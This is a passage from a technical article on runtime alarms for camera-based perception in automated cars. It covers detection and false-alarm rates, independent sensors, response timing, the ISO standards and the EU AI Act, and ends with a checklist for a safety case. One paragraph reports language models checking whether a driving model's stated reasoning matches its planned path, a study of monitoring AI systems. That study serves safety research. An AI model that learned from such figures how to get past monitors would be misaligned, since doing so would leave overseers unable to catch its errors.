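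In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the classifier got 163 of about 5,000 test pictures wrong. CLIP, a separate network classifying the pictures directly, got 145 of those right. An alarm that sounded whenever the two disagreed would therefore have caught at least 89% of the classifier's errors. CLIP was wrong on about 60 pictures in all, 18 of which the classifier also got wrong, so the alarm would have sounded falsely on about 42.

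| Alarm | Source of its evidence | Errors caught | Correct cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwalbe and colleagues, sensitive setting | The detector's own layers | At least 98% | About 90% |
| Schwalbe and colleagues, strict setting | The detector's own layers | About 10% | About 1% |
| Hu and colleagues, overall | The classifier's own code | 16% | 5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, ImageNet | The same CLIP model | 28% to 31% | 5% |
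| Disagreement with CLIP | A separate network | At least 89% | About 1% |

The tasks differ, so the table is not a ranking, but most of these figures would need to be much better for an alarm in a real car. A camera system that checks ten frames a second and flags 5% of the frames it gets right would sound a false alarm every two seconds on average.

Separate networks do not fail independently either. If CLIP's errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, the two would have shared about two errors, but they shared 18. Some pictures are hard for any network. CLIP was also more accurate than the classifier it would have checked, which is a reason to use CLIP as the classifier instead, but Hu and colleagues consider it too demanding to run during operation.

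A different kind of sensor can remove some of the common causes. A moving car has no access to the true answer, so a monitor needs indirect evidence, which can come from a second sensor, knowledge of the physical world, consistency over time or the network's internal decision process (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023, *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*). Low sun that dazzles a camera does not affect a radar. A laser scanner could detect the mattress in the road even though no concept describes it, so an alarm could sound when the scanner finds an obstacle and every concept reading is "no".

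Independence has drawbacks too. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, note that a laser alone cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a vehicle, and a car that stopped for everything would be unusable. A monitor that uses only the camera image may also miss a particular network's weaknesses, which one that reads the network's internal layers might detect. The survey favours having different people design the system and its monitor, to avoid shared bias, and reports that monitors based on expert rules seem to raise more false alarms.

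A separate monitor also needs the right information. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) used language models to judge whether a driving model's written reasoning matched its planned path. The large model Claude Opus 5.5 reached an F1 score of 0.61 when given the path as raw coordinates, and 0.82 when also given its position relative to the lanes. With the lane information, a model with only 4 billion parameters scored 0.71.

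### An alarm is only as good as the response

Even a correct alarm may come too late because, as Cheng and colleagues note, the car keeps moving between the error and its detection. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels about seven metres while the alarm waits for five consistent frames at ten frames a second.

*RESCUE* (2026) tested alarms for robots by their consequences as well as by how accurately they predicted failure. In the main tests with capable robots, it found no evidence that any type of alarm did better than never intervening. In five of eight combinations of alarm and response, the best threshold was one at which the alarm never sounded. Changing the response to the same alarm could improve the outcome, so a developer cannot judge an alarm without knowing what it triggers. For the construction-zone assistant, a false alarm might transfer control of the car to a driver who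 was not expecting it.

### What the standards and the AI Act require

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different causes of harm in road vehicles.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a memory chip fault that changes a concept reading. It requires developers to argue with evidence that they have achieved functional safety. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018), the standard does not address how well a system performs when nothing is broken.

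ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers that case. It calls for the absence of unreasonable risk from inadequate specification or performance, such as when a working encoder misses a faded roadwork sign. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, which could include a driver who trusts the concept display and stops watching the road.

**ISO/PAS 8800**, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties that developers can use to argue that an AI system poses no unreasonable risk. Its chapters cover safety requirements, data, testing, safety analysis and operation. They include guidance on collecting data from vehicles on the road, periodically re-evaluating the safety argument, and reapproving a system after retraining. ISO lists both this document and ISO 21448 for revision.

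Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret, override and stop it. The article applies to cars only indirectly, because Article 2 leaves them to the EU's vehicle-approval law. The Commission must take the oversight requirements into account when it makes AI rules under that law.

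A concept layer can supply evidence for some of these requirements, such as a more detailed specification or a more readable output, but it does not satisfy any of them on its own. It does not establish that the remaining risk is acceptable or give anyone a way to stop the car.

### What a safety case would have to show

Before a safety case counts concept readings as a safeguard, it needs evidence on at least the following points.

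1. **The hazard.** The developer names the harmful event, the readings that should reveal it, and the error rate that the vehicle can tolerate. The thresholds for each concept follow from that rate.

2. **The decision path.** Leakage and replacement tests on the released version show that the decision depends on the displayed concepts.

3. **The readings.** People have labelled what is visible in each test picture, and the developer reports missed objects and false alarms separately for night, rain, dirt and partial cover.

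4. **The alarm's record on dangerous errors.** To show with 95% confidence that an alarm catches at least 90% of them, a developer needs 29 independent examples without a single failure. The best traffic-sign model made only one roadwork error in testing, so the developer would have to collect many more. The alarm should also do better than a simple confidence threshold at the same false-alarm rate.

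5. **Shared causes.** The developer measures how often the alarm stays silent when the system is wrong, and repeats the test with glare, fog and a damaged camera. If the alarm shares the system's encoder, the safety case cannot multiply the two failure rates as if they were independent.

6. **The response.** *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying the assumption behind each alarm, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible. For a sign without a readable shape, that might mean checking ten times a second, sounding the alarm after three blank readings and asking the driver to take over while there is still time. Simulations should show that this response causes less harm than doing nothing.

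7. **Failure of the monitor.** Old data, a wrong threshold or a flood of alerts can disable it. The car needs a basic protection, such as emergency braking from a separate sensor, that keeps working when this happens.

8. **The operator.** If a person has to act on the readings, tests with representative operators show that they do so correctly and in time.

9. **Changes after release.** The developer records alarms and missed errors on the road, and repeats the relevant tests whenever the model, the camera or the area of use changes.
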